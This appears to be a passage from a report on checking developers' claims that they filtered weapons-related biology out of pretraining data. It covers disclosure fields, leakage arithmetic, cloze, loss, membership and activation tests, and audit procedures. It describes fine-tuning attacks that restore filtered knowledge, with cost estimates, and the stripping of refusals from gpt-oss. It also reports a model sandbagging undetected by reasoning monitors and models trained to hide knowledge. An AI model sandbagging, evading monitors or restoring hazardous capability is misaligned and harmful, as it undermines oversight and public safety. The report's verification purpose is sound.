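| Unfiltered twin | Test scores of both models, and any other difference between them | That a low score comes only from refusal training or a weak model |
| Later data | Everything added after the main run, and whether the filter covered it | That later training put the knowledge back |
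| Version and date | The exact model, the version of the filter and the date of the statement | That the statement describes an earlier model |
| Who checked | The checker's name, what they could see, and what they did not check | That nobody outside the company has seen the evidence |

A reader can also check the fields against one another. Suppose a developer writes that its filter covered millions of biology papers and removed none. Some of those papers would almost certainly fall under any serious weapons policy, so either the filter did not run on them or the policy is very narrow.

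Every field except the last depends on the developer's word. An outside check makes the other nine more credible, but only for the parts the checker examined, so the last field should also list what the checker did not examine.

### What "0.5% removed" leaves out

The share of data removed is probably the easiest figure to publish, because developers can have the filter count what it removes. A developer that has already described its method reaches step five of the five-step scale by adding this number, but readers may still be unable to tell whether the filter worked.

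Take a corpus of 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. The filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which means that it wrongly removes one harmless document in every 200. Write *N* for the number of documents, *H* for the number of hazardous ones, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then:

- removed documents = *rH* + *f*(*N* − *H*)
- precision = *rH* / removed documents
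- leakage = (1 − *r*)*H*

The filter removes 95,000 of the 100,000 hazardous documents and leaves 5,000 in the corpus. It also removes 49,999,500 harmless documents, so about 0.2% of the roughly 50 million documents it removes are hazardous (its precision). The developer can truthfully report that it removed 0.5% of its data.

It could report the same figure if the filter were much worse. The next table changes only the recall.

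| Recall | Documents removed | Share removed | Precision | Hazardous documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49,999,500 | 0.50% | 0% | 100,000 |
| 50% | 50,049,500 | 0.50% | 0.10% | 50,000 |
| 95% | 50,094,500 | 0.50% | 0.19% | 5,000 |
| 99% | 50,098,500 | 0.50% | 0.20% | 1,000 |

A filter that catches no hazardous documents and a nearly perfect one both remove 0.50% of the corpus, because hazardous documents are so rare here that the share removed depends almost entirely on how many harmless documents the filter deletes by mistake. A reader can infer from "0.5% removed" roughly how much useful text the model lost, but not that 5,000 hazardous documents got through.

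Precision isn't enough to judge a filter either. It barely changes between the last two rows, while leakage falls by a factor of five. Low precision also isn't necessarily a fault, since a developer may be willing to lose 0.5% of its corpus to catch more of the dangerous data.

### Estimating the leakage

No developer knows *H*, so developers have to estimate the leakage. The two obvious ways to do this are harder than they look.

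The developer can start from the removed documents. Specialists read a random sample of them and use the hazardous share to estimate how many hazardous documents the filter caught, which is 95,000 in this example. The leakage is that number multiplied by (1 − *r*)/*r*, where *r* is the filter's recall. With a recall of 95% the leakage is 5,000, but if the true recall were 80%, it would be 23,750. An error of 15 percentage points in recall makes the estimate wrong by a factor of almost five, so the quality of the labelled test set used to measure recall matters a great deal.

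Alternatively, specialists can read a random sample of the documents that the filter kept, but finding nothing hazardous in 100,000 documents is weak evidence that the filter worked. In this example, about one kept document in two million is hazardous, so specialists who read 100,000 have a 95% chance of finding nothing. They would still have a 37% chance of finding nothing if the filter had caught no hazardous documents at all. As a rule of thumb, after no finds in *n* documents, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For this sample, that rate would mean about 300,000 hazardous documents, three times as many as the corpus contained before filtering.

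Specialists can do better by reading more of the documents that scored just below the classifier's threshold. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 missed documents are among the 1% of kept documents with the highest scores. A sample of 100,000 from that group would contain about four of them, which is enough for a rough estimate. This method still fails for text that the classifier scores far too low, such as pages in a language missing from its training data. Readers need to know how the developer sampled before giving the estimate any weight.

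Overall recall can also be high when a filter misses much of the material on one type of weapon. If 90,000 of the hazardous documents concern biology and 10,000 concern chemistry, a filter could catch 99% of the biology documents and only 59% of the chemistry documents and still have an overall recall of 95%. A developer that gives the full breakdown only to a vetted auditor could still publish a minimum, for example that recall is at least 90% for every type of weapon.

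### The Deep Ignorance filter, field by field

The Deep Ignorance paper by O'Brien and colleagues is probably the fullest public documentation of a weapons-related text filter, and it fills most of the ten fields.

**Policy.** The filter targeted the material behind the biology part of WMDP, so the specialists who wrote that benchmark in effect wrote the policy. It covers six topics, including dual-use virology, reverse genetics and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The labelled papers on those topics, and 66,360 more on general biology, come from the PubMed database. Readers can see what the policy includes and that it covers no chemical, radiological or nuclear material.

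**Sources and stages.** The main run used about 410 million web documents. The final stage used 50 billion tokens, of which half were more web pages, 30% were academic or encyclopedic text and 20% were examples of questions and instructions. The team reports the share of documents it filtered out in each stage, so readers can confirm that the richer final stage was filtered too.

**Filter stages and thresholds.** The team used Meta's Llama 3.3 to extract keywords and then to confirm that each one was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept a term only if targeted papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers. The classifier reads a long document in pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores above 0.0105, so long documents have more chances to be flagged.

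By contrast, Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939 for their CBRN filter. Each classifier has its own scale, so this does not mean the Anthropic filter is more lenient. Outsiders can interpret a threshold only if the developer also gives the share of documents removed at that setting, or the recall.

Even the Deep Ignorance documentation contains small inconsistencies. The team writes in one sentence that a document goes to the classifier if it contains "two or more" listed terms, but implies in the next that it must contain more than two. The main text gives 24,453 as the number of papers behind the keyword list, while the appendix gives 15,231, the number set aside for training. Readers can settle these points because the team released its code, which they couldn't do if a company published only a paragraph.

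The team tested the keyword list on labelled documents it had not used to build the list. The first test set contained papers and versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The list's recall on this set was 98.0%. The team then added 7,664 web pages, labelled by Llama 3.3, to make the test more like real training data. Recall on this larger set was 98.2%.

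The team drew the targeted web pages from documents that the keyword list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them, and the result is not evidence that the list works on web pages. The published counts fit this exactly. If the list caught all 1,027 pages, recall would rise from 98.02% to 98.21%, which is the figure in the paper. The 98% therefore describes scientific papers and rewritten papers. The list could miss a forum post that discusses the same subject in everyday words, and the test set would not contain that post.

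Readers can find the gap only because the team disclosed how it made the set. If it had published only "98% recall", the result would have looked better but been less informative.

The precision figures, 58% on the first set and 44% on the second, don't carry over to the real corpus. More than a third of the documents in the larger test set were on target, far more than in ordinary web text. With a classifier threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, while the keyword list alone removed 8.42%. If the classifier was roughly right at that threshold, only about one in nine documents the list removed was on target.

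For the classifier itself, the team's description covers the training data, the settings and the threshold, but not recall or precision.

**Share removed.** The team reports the percentage of documents removed by every version of the filter, but the percentage of tokens would help too. In the final stage, a document from the Semantic Scholar collection averaged about 370 tokens and a web page about 1,220. If all the removed documents had come from Semantic Scholar, removing 9.4% of documents would have removed only about 6% of the tokens.

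**Leakage.** The team doesn't estimate how many targeted documents the list missed, but the formula above allows a very rough estimate. If one in nine of the documents the list removed from the main run was on target, it caught about 3.9 million targeted documents. It would have missed about 79,000 at 98% recall and about 430,000 at 90%. The filter worked despite this leakage, though a larger model can learn more from a few documents.

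**Unfiltered twin.** The filtered models repeated a small part of their training data so that they trained on as many tokens as their unfiltered twin. They lost about half of the twin's above-chance score on one question format and practically all of it on another. Each training run took about 15,600 Nvidia H100 chip-hours, which costs roughly $62,500 at $4 an hour. A company that cannot afford a full-size twin could train a small pair like this one and say so.

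**Later data.** This field matters because some of the released versions were trained further on text related to the target. Circuit breaking needs examples of the targeted text, and two other versions trained on falsified copies of the targeted papers. The team hoped the false information would make the models more resistant, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text was enough to help the models exploit patterns in the questions. A developer that filters its corpus and later trains on synthetic science text could undo some of the filtering in the same way.

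**Version.** The team published a list of the filtering used for each of its 18 models. Readers need it because "Weak Filter" in the main text refers to a model that had only the keyword filter in its main run, while the released model with "weak-filter" throughout its name used both filtering stages throughout training.

Several members of the research team work at the UK AI Security Institute, so their involvement was not an independent audit. But outsiders can repeat most of the work with the public code, data and models. In research, that is a reasonable substitute for an audit.

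### A one-page disclosure

A commercial developer could publish a page like the one below. The company, model and figures are invented, and the corpus is the one from the worked example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content policy and its authors | Our policy covers making, enhancing and delivering biological and chemical weapons. It keeps textbook biology, public-health advice and news. It does not cover nuclear or radiological material. Six specialists wrote it, four of them from outside the company. |
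| Sources and stages | The filter ran on web pages, books, licensed papers and code, and on midtraining and fine-tuning data. It did not run on web pages in some less common languages. Our auditor has the list. |
| Filter | A keyword list flags documents, and a classifier then reads each flagged document in full. We remove the whole document if any passage scores above the threshold. |
| Accuracy | Recall is 95% (range 93 to 97%) and at least 90% for each type of weapon. Specialists measured it on 600 hazardous documents that they found in the corpus without using our filter. Precision is 0.2%: they found 38 hazardous documents in a random sample of 20,000 removed ones. |
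| Share removed | 0.5% of documents and 0.6% of tokens. We removed 0.4% of web pages and 6% of scientific papers. |
| Leakage | About 5,000 hazardous documents remain (range 2,000 to 10,000). We calculated this from the recall and the precision. It excludes the languages that we did not filter. |
| Unfiltered twin | We trained a pair of models at a tenth of the released model's size. On weapons-related biology, the unfiltered one scored 71% and the filtered one 38%. On general biology, they scored 80% and 79%. We did not train a full-size twin. |
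| Later data | Our filter covered the text in our reinforcement learning tasks. An earlier model of ours, trained without this filter, wrote part of the fine-tuning data. The product can search the web. |
| Version and date | Model 2.0, filter version 3, statement of 12 May 2026. |
| Who checked | An outside laboratory drew its own samples on our systems and recalculated the accuracy and leakage figures. It did not check that we trained the released model on this corpus. |

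The admissions are the most useful part of the page. A specialist would ask first about the unfiltered languages and the synthetic data from an older model, then about whether the result for the small pair holds at full size. The figures are also detailed enough to recalculate. A reader can multiply 0.2% by 50 million removed documents, apply the recall and get close to the stated leakage.

Writing the page would cost little. The main expenses are the specialists' reading time and the small pair of models. A developer that has not paid for these can still fill in the other fields and write "not measured" where it has no figure.

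### What the transparency indexes ask for

Some outside groups score developers on what they publish, and one used to ask directly about filtering. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a list of 100 yes-or-no indicators, included an item called "Harmful data filtration". A developer earned the point by describing the filter it used to remove harmful content or by reporting that it did not filter for such content. Rewarding the second answer was sensible because the index measures openness and a plain "no" is informative. However, the examples of harmful content were violence and child sexual abuse material, so a developer could earn the point without considering weapons.

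The item no longer exists in that form. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced or revised most of the list, and none of the 100 current indicators mentions harmful-data filtering. It merged several older data items into the three on data processing. OpenAI scored zero on those three, and a developer can earn full marks on them without mentioning weapons. The indicators on safety mitigations during development cover only measures taken after pretraining, so a developer gets no credit there for filtering its pretraining data.

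Two other indicators come closer to making a claim checkable. One is whether a third party has direct access to the training data, and the other is whether the developer describes the data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. Both belong to a group of five indicators on the properties of the data. The 13 companies averaged 15% on this group, and eight scored zero. IBM earned all five points, along with every other point for the resources used to build its model, so a commercial developer can evidently be open about its data. However, IBM's model is much smaller than the leading ones, and the company sells mainly to other businesses.

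Wan and colleagues also found that no company discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. This affects any comparison with an unfiltered twin. If copies of a public test such as WMDP are in the training data, the filter will probably remove them, and the twin will score higher partly because it was trained on the questions.

According to the summary page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before, and the mean score fell by 17 points to 41.

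Readers can check any other scorecard, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, by asking whether a company could get full marks without describing a weapons filter. Reporting standards for biological evaluations cover tests on a finished model, so a company that followed one perfectly would fill in little more than the twin field, and only if it had trained a twin.

Restoring a filtering item to an index would be fairly easy, because scorers only judge whether a developer has disclosed something, but requiring accurate answers by law is harder. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that policymakers should not demand disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also set up a process for verifying them. The paper adds that privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate complaints about misleading data disclosures.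 In a filtering disclosure, the hardest figures to verify are recall, the share of data removed and the leakage. An agency could confirm who wrote the policy with a few interviews, but to confirm those figures it would need someone with access to the corpus who can recognise hazardous biology.

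## Testing whether a model never learned the material

A model may answer wrongly or refuse to answer even when its weights contain the relevant knowledge. On one long-answer biology test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then trained it not to refuse and gave it extra practice in biology, after which it outscored the human experts. Some of that gain was new ability, but a tester who relied on the original score would have badly underestimated the model.

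Whether knowledge counts as hidden or missing depends on what a tester may do to the model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) counts knowledge as hidden if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out without changing the weights. That definition works for a closed model. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so a tester also has to measure how much training brings the knowledge back and compare that with how much a model that never saw the subject would need.

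The tests below run from those that need only an ordinary account to those that need the weights and a supply of specialist text.

### Questions without reference material

Anyone who can use a model can ask it questions, as long as they can turn off web search and keep relevant documents out of the prompt. The results are easy to misread, and O'Brien and colleagues took more care than most to avoid this. They trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models long enough for the version trained on unfiltered data to score above 50% on the biology part of WMDP, so it had some knowledge that filtering could remove.

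Random guessing on WMDP's four-option questions scores 25%, but always picking the longest option scores 46%. Three capable language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer choices. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three models got right this way and reported results on the other 868 separately.

The table gives the share of correct answers. The strong filter used the keyword list alone, and the weak filter added the classifier in the final stage of training.

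| Test | Unfiltered twin | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 questions with guessable answers | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Fill-in version, 1,076 questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models got about half of the guessable questions right, so a tester who used the full set would probably have overestimated what they knew. They scored 34% or 35% on the 868 harder questions, which is still better than guessing, because luck moves a pure guesser's score there by about three points either way.

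A filter could also lower scores by leaving the model with less practice on multiple-choice tests. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, after screening them with the keyword list. Both models gained about two points on the harder questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points. Lack of practice with the format therefore explains little of the difference.

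Written answers leave less room for guessing. Rathi and Radford asked their largest models common health questions and had another language model grade the replies. Models trained with token filtering gave correct answers a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a smaller effect. Grading by another model adds errors. A model that writes badly will also score poorly whatever it knows, so the researchers checked that the filtered models could still follow ordinary instructions.

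### Fill-in tests

In a fill-in test, also called a cloze test, the tester gives the model the question followed by one possible answer, without showing it the others. The tester records the probability the model assigns to that answer, adjusts it for length, and repeats this for the other three. The answer with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's choice. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model, but for a hosted model the service has to provide them.

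O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make sense only with all the answers in view, such as those with an "all of the above" option. On the remaining 1,076, both filtered models scored within the range expected from guessing, around 25%. This result is clearer than the multiple-choice one, but the test is also harder. The unfiltered twin scored only 11 points above guessing, and a twin that scored near chance would have left no gap to measure.

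Another experiment suggests that the multiple-choice scores overstate what the filtered models knew. The researchers searched for small changes to a model's internal activations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes while the model answered other questions. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not their fill-in scores. The researchers suspect that the changes taught the models to pick better among the options. When a model scores noticeably higher on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in questions, a tester should trust the fill-in score more.

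### Loss on held-out text

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts a text it has not trained on. For a text of *n* tokens,

loss = −(1/*n*) × the sum of ln *p* over all the tokens,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss rises by *d*, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token shrinks by a factor of *e*^(−*d*). Loss suits small models because it changes smoothly. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on the text of correct exam answers because a small model's exam score can stay near chance even while its predictions improve.

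Maiwald and colleagues, for example, removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data of a protein model with 650 million parameters. Its loss on viral sequences was 0.16 higher than the unfiltered model's, meaning it typically gave the right answer about 15% less probability. On non-viral sequences, the loss at every model size stayed within 0.006 of the unfiltered model's.

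Outsiders cannot learn much from one loss figure, because technical prose is hard for any model to predict. They need to compare the model's loss on the filtered subject with its loss on a neighbouring subject, and compare both figures with those of other models of similar general ability. A filter should raise the model's loss on the filtered subject, and the other models should not show the same rise. The test text should also be newer than the training data, since a model can predict a passage well just because it has memorised it.

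Loss also makes some filters look more effective than they are. Rathi and Radford note that masking marked tokens directly affects what loss measures, which is one reason they added exams and written answers. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, so the exam results agreed with the loss for those models.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to work out from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular document. A tester could use it to check a filter by looking for traces of a paper that the policy excludes, but in practice it works poorly for single documents.

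The most careful test is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, data order and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo 2 models, so the researchers could repeat the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for the one-billion-parameter model and change only a few documents. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents of similar length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to go into the training data. They used the institute's own run, which was identical except for the swapped text, as the comparison.

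They then compared how well the two models predicted each document. Given one document the model had seen and one it had not, this comparison ranked them correctly 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But accusing a developer requires a test with few false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. Refinements, including a separate threshold for each type of source, raised this to 31%. Methods that use no comparison model did little better than guessing.

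Suppose a raw corpus held 1,000 hazardous papers and the filter removed 950. With a 1% false alarm rate and a 3.8% detection rate, the test would flag about 2 of the 50 papers that got through and 9 or 10 of those the filter removed, so most of the flags would be wrong.

Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using one of the strongest known methods, which involves training many comparison models. The method's ranking accuracy stayed below 70% in practical settings for models of up to one billion parameters.

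Groups of documents leave much clearer evidence than single documents. Banaei and colleagues calculate that, using the exact twin, 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needs 14 pairs if it instead uses a model that someone else trains from the same recipe with the data in a different order, and 87 if it uses the public checkpoint from before the final stage. The test began to catch most single documents between four and eight exposures, so a filter that let through a widely copied text would be easier to expose.

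These results don't transfer easily to a commercial model. The tester needs similar documents that the developer certainly did not use, perhaps papers published after it collected its data, and a close comparison model, which hardly anyone outside the company will have. Without matched documents, the test can mislead badly. Banaei and colleagues found that the retrained model also got better at predicting physics, mathematics and computing papers that they had not added, and this improvement was larger than the extra effect of adding a given paper. A developer that filtered out every dangerous paper but kept the surrounding biology would see the same kind of improvement on the filtered papers, and a careless tester could mistake it for leakage.

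Traces also fade as training continues. Documents from about the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their original effect by its end. Later training as an assistant left 89% of the average effect. Failing to find a trace is therefore weak evidence that a filter worked, especially for text from early in a long pretraining run.

### Reading the model's activations

With access to the weights, a tester can look at the numbers that pass through the model as it reads a question. Dingeto borrowed an idea from police work, where examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and watch for a stronger reaction to the true one. Applied to a model, the method has three steps:

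1. Take questions that the model answers correctly when nothing discourages it, and record its activations, *x*, at the end of each answer option.
2. Subtract the average *x* of the wrong options from the *x* of the right one, and average the differences over all the questions. The result is a direction, *w*, that marks "the option this model treats as correct".
3. For a new question, multiply each option's *x* by *w* and take the highest result as the answer that the model recognises.

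Dingeto told eight open models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The method still picked out the right answer 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 28 to 40% for questions the models could not answer. It also worked on models that had learned to underperform, on one that answered properly only when given a password, and on one that had undergone circuit breaking.

When unlearning had removed the knowledge, the readings fell to the level of questions whose answers the model never knew. The test can therefore separate a model that refuses to answer from one that lacks the knowledge. But it probably can't distinguish an unlearned model from a filtered one, even though light fine-tuning can bring back some unlearned knowledge. Dingeto does not claim that the knowledge is permanently gone.

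*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise models that had undergone unlearning. Classifiers that read a model's activations just before it chose each word were almost always right, while those that read the text of its answers did much worse. A tester could also probe the activations for recognition of the right answers. If they show neither that recognition nor traces of unlearning, filtering becomes a more likely explanation. But the classifier learns from known examples, so it might miss an unlearning method it wasn't trained on.

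If a model shows traces of unlearning, a low test score is no longer evidence of filtering. The developer may still have told the truth about filtering, since it could have used both methods. Dingeto also warns that a model can be trained to defeat this kind of reading, which matters if the developer has a reason to pass the test.

### The cost of restoring the ability

The most informative test is to train the model on the missing subject and see how quickly it gains the ability. The tester needs suitable training text and either the model's weights or a service that allows fine-tuning.

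O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by training them on WMDP's collection of biology papers, in two passes totaling about 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice changing all the parameters and twice changing only a small set of added ones. Filtering resisted this attack more than ten times as well as methods applied after pretraining did. The researchers call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because someone else might find a better attack.

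The shape of the recovery is as informative as its length. Glarou and Jaggi took a model trained on filtered data and applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject. Unlearning raised the model's loss on medical text. During fine-tuning, that loss fell steeply at first, then approached the curve of the model that had only been filtered. The early drop came from the model recovering hidden knowledge, and the later, slower decline came from learning.

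A model's question scores before an attack are a poor guide to how much training the attack will need. At one billion parameters, the RMU model was worse at predicting correct medical answers than a model trained against medical text throughout pretraining. But the RMU model needed 150,000 tokens of further training to match the unfiltered model on medical articles, while the model trained against medical text needed 2.1 million.

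Training on harmless text is a useful control. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on encyclopedia articles, the circuit-broken models recovered the suppressed knowledge but the filtered ones did not. The articles could only bring out knowledge that was already in the weights. The control is imperfect because harmless training can also improve a related skill. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered protein model on experimental data about non-viral proteins alone, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap created by filtering. It still did worse than an unfiltered model given the same training, so comparing the two remained informative.

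Glarou and Jaggi's recovery figure is 100,000 tokens and O'Brien and colleagues' is more than 300 million, probably largely because they measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the training settings that reached their target with the fewest tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues report one learning rate for their attack. A claim that a model resists 300 million tokens means little unless the developer states what counted as recovery and how hard it tried to find a faster attack.

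### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for a different purpose, to find out how dangerous the model could become after release. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

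They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it with a web browser on public and internal data, including WMDP itself and laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model. The resulting model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one biology test and lower on the others. On a set of tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model with browsing. Even after training on finding errors in protocols, it remained worse at this than human experts.

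The study supports a claim about the model's worst-case ability. It shows little about the data filter, because a model with a browser can look up facts it never learned and the researchers had no unfiltered version of the model to attack in the same way. If they had attacked both, the difference in the effort needed would have measured how much protection the filter added. They also attacked only their own model, so they probably understated what an attacker could get from the rival models they used for comparison.

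### The protein models, and the price of undoing a filter

Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered models with unfiltered counterparts at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed and checked every few hundred steps whether each model had caught up with its counterpart. Catching up took less than half an exaFLOP (a billion billion calculations) at 150 million parameters, 4 to 5 exaFLOPs at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. For the largest model, that would take 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The range is wide because the researchers tested that model at only four points as it caught up.

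The recovery was also nearly complete. After the same further training, the restored model and its unfiltered twin performed almost identically on viral proteins that neither had been trained on. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between model sizes, but the recovery itself is hard to doubt.

The same paper estimates that someone could undo the filter on O'Brien and colleagues' language model for less than 100 dollars. The four attack runs took 17 hours in total on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. That is about 10 chip-hours per run, rounded up, which costs 50 dollars at five dollars per chip-hour.

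They state two of the estimate's assumptions, that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a language model. The first holds for protein models, because public databases contain the sequences. It is much less certain for real weapons information, since even WMDP's fairly harmless substitute was expensive to build. They also assume that the 17 hours covered all four runs together. O'Brien and colleagues' wording leaves this unclear, and if each run took 17 hours, one would cost about 170 dollars.

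The word "undo" is the weakest part of the claim. The 50 dollars pays for the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried, after which their filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one, and nobody has shown that this amount is enough for full recovery. Even so, if the cost per token rises in proportion to the number of parameters, the same attack on a model the size of Beam would cost about 3,600 dollars, which would not stop a determined group that had suitable text.

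### What can mislead a tester

Outsiders don't have a version of the model trained without the filter. They can compare the model with others of similar general ability and look for an unusual weakness in the filtered subject, but the comparison model's training data may have been filtered too. OpenAI, for example, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose data was probably filtered. A developer could help by releasing two small matched models, one trained with the filter and one without.

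A low score is evidence of filtering only if a comparable unfiltered model would do clearly better. Rathi and Radford gave up testing their smaller models on exam questions because even the unfiltered ones did too badly for a filter to make a visible difference. In the protein study, filtering significantly harmed predictions of mutation effects only in the two largest models.

**A model that has been through unlearning can look like one that never learned the material.** Unlearning can lower question scores, raise the loss and remove signs of the knowledge from activation readings, so a tester should try a short round of fine-tuning to see whether the knowledge returns before concluding that the filter worked. If the developer allows it, a simpler method is to test the checkpoint saved at the end of pretraining, before any refusal training or unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues' main comparison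 used models at roughly this stage. An outside tester would still have to trust that the released model was trained from that checkpoint.

**A model may underperform on purpose**, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported that in adversarial tests, where it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag without detection by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI says Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Still, the sandbagging result weakens any claim that rests on low scores from a very capable model, because a tester who finds nothing suspicious in the model's reasoning cannot rule out that it held back. Dingeto's results on models trained to underperform show that activation readings offer a partial check. Fine-tuning offers another, since a model that already knows the answers should improve much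 faster than one that has to learn them.

The table assumes that the tester has switched off web search, except where it mentions a browser.

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers the questions well | It has the knowledge, whatever the developer removed | Whether the policy, the filter or its coverage fell short |
| The model refuses | Refusal training works on these questions | Whether the knowledge is there |
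| Scores are low, and general ability is low too | The model is weak | Whether the developer filtered anything |
| Multiple-choice scores beat guessing, but fill-in scores don't | The model is picking up clues from the options | How it would do on written answers |
| The twin does clearly better on fill-in questions, and general scores match | Filtering removed the knowledge | How long the gap would last under fine-tuning |
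| Loss is unusually high on one subject only | The model learned less about that subject | Whether filtering or unlearning caused it |
| Membership inference flags one document | Very little, since false alarms are common | Whether the model trained on it |
| Membership inference flags a group against matched documents | Some of that group got into training | How many hazardous documents the filter missed |
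| Activations point to the right answer while the output is wrong | The model is hiding the knowledge | Whether it does so by training or by strategy |
| Activations show no recognition, but show traces of unlearning | The developer suppressed the knowledge after pretraining | Whether it also filtered the data |
| Scores jump after brief training on harmless text | The knowledge was probably hidden | Whether general improvement explains part of the jump |
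| Scores recover slowly, at the pace of a model known to lack the subject | The model never learned the material | Whether a better attack would be faster |
| A fine-tuned model with a browser scores highly | An attacker could reach that level | What the model learned in pretraining |

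## Letting outsiders inspect the corpus and the filter

Tests on a finished model cannot show which documents a developer removed, so outsiders have to examine the data itself. Developers hesitate to allow this for some of the same reasons that they publish little, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) cites user privacy as another. It notes that researchers who do get access typically have to sign lengthy legal agreements, visit a secure site, or accept strict limits on their questions. An auditor can avoid much of this by sending a program to the data and taking away only the results.

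### Sending a query to the data

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data its owner will not release, tried this with EleutherAI on a private training corpus. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the demonstration, and the example code dates from October 2024. The partners used PySyft, an OpenMined software library, and worked in five steps:

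1. The developer gives the auditor mock data, which has the same structure as the real corpus but invented content.
2. The auditor writes a query, which can be any Python program, and tests it on the mock data.
3. The developer reads the code and either asks for changes or approves it.
4. The developer runs the approved query on the real corpus.
5. The developer checks the output and releases all or part of it to the auditor.

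The auditor never reads the corpus. The developer reviews the code because a program meant to count documents could also copy them into its output.

EleutherAI hosted a corpus of more than 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web pages. A smaller part came from a private dataset that the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) had supplied, with many documents about three organisms. The partners chose fairly harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones: *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium common in laboratories; influenza virus; and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes mild illness in most adults. The evaluator searched for the organisms with TF-IDF, which ranks a document highly if it uses a search term often and few other documents use it.

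| Search term | Share of documents returned | Precision | Recall | Relevant documents this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 | about 20 |
| "RSV" | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 | about 10 |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 | about 20 |

The last column can be calculated from the others if the corpus held 200,000 documents. It shows that the recall figures are based on very few documents. If the search found six of ten RSV documents, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

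OpenMined suggests that the search did best on *subtilis* because the name has fewer written variations than the others. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. Searching by meaning instead of by keyword would probably have found more, but the partners were testing the procedure and wanted to know only whether the corpus mentioned the organisms. An auditor of a weapons filter needs to know how many hazardous documents remain, and can't learn that from a search that misses four in ten.

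The partners could calculate precision and recall only because they knew which documents were relevant. Nobody has such labels for a commercial corpus, and OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure how well a query works before they send it. An auditor could also test the filter with documents known to be relevant. Specialists could write 300 documents that the developer's policy clearly covers, and the developer could mix them into its raw data before filtering. If the filter removes all 300, its recall on documents of that kind is very probably at least 99%. Spreading them over every source would also test coverage, since a document in a source that skipped the filter would survive. The developer would have to delete any survivors before training, and the result would be weak evidence of how the filter handles hazardous text that looks different from the planted documents.

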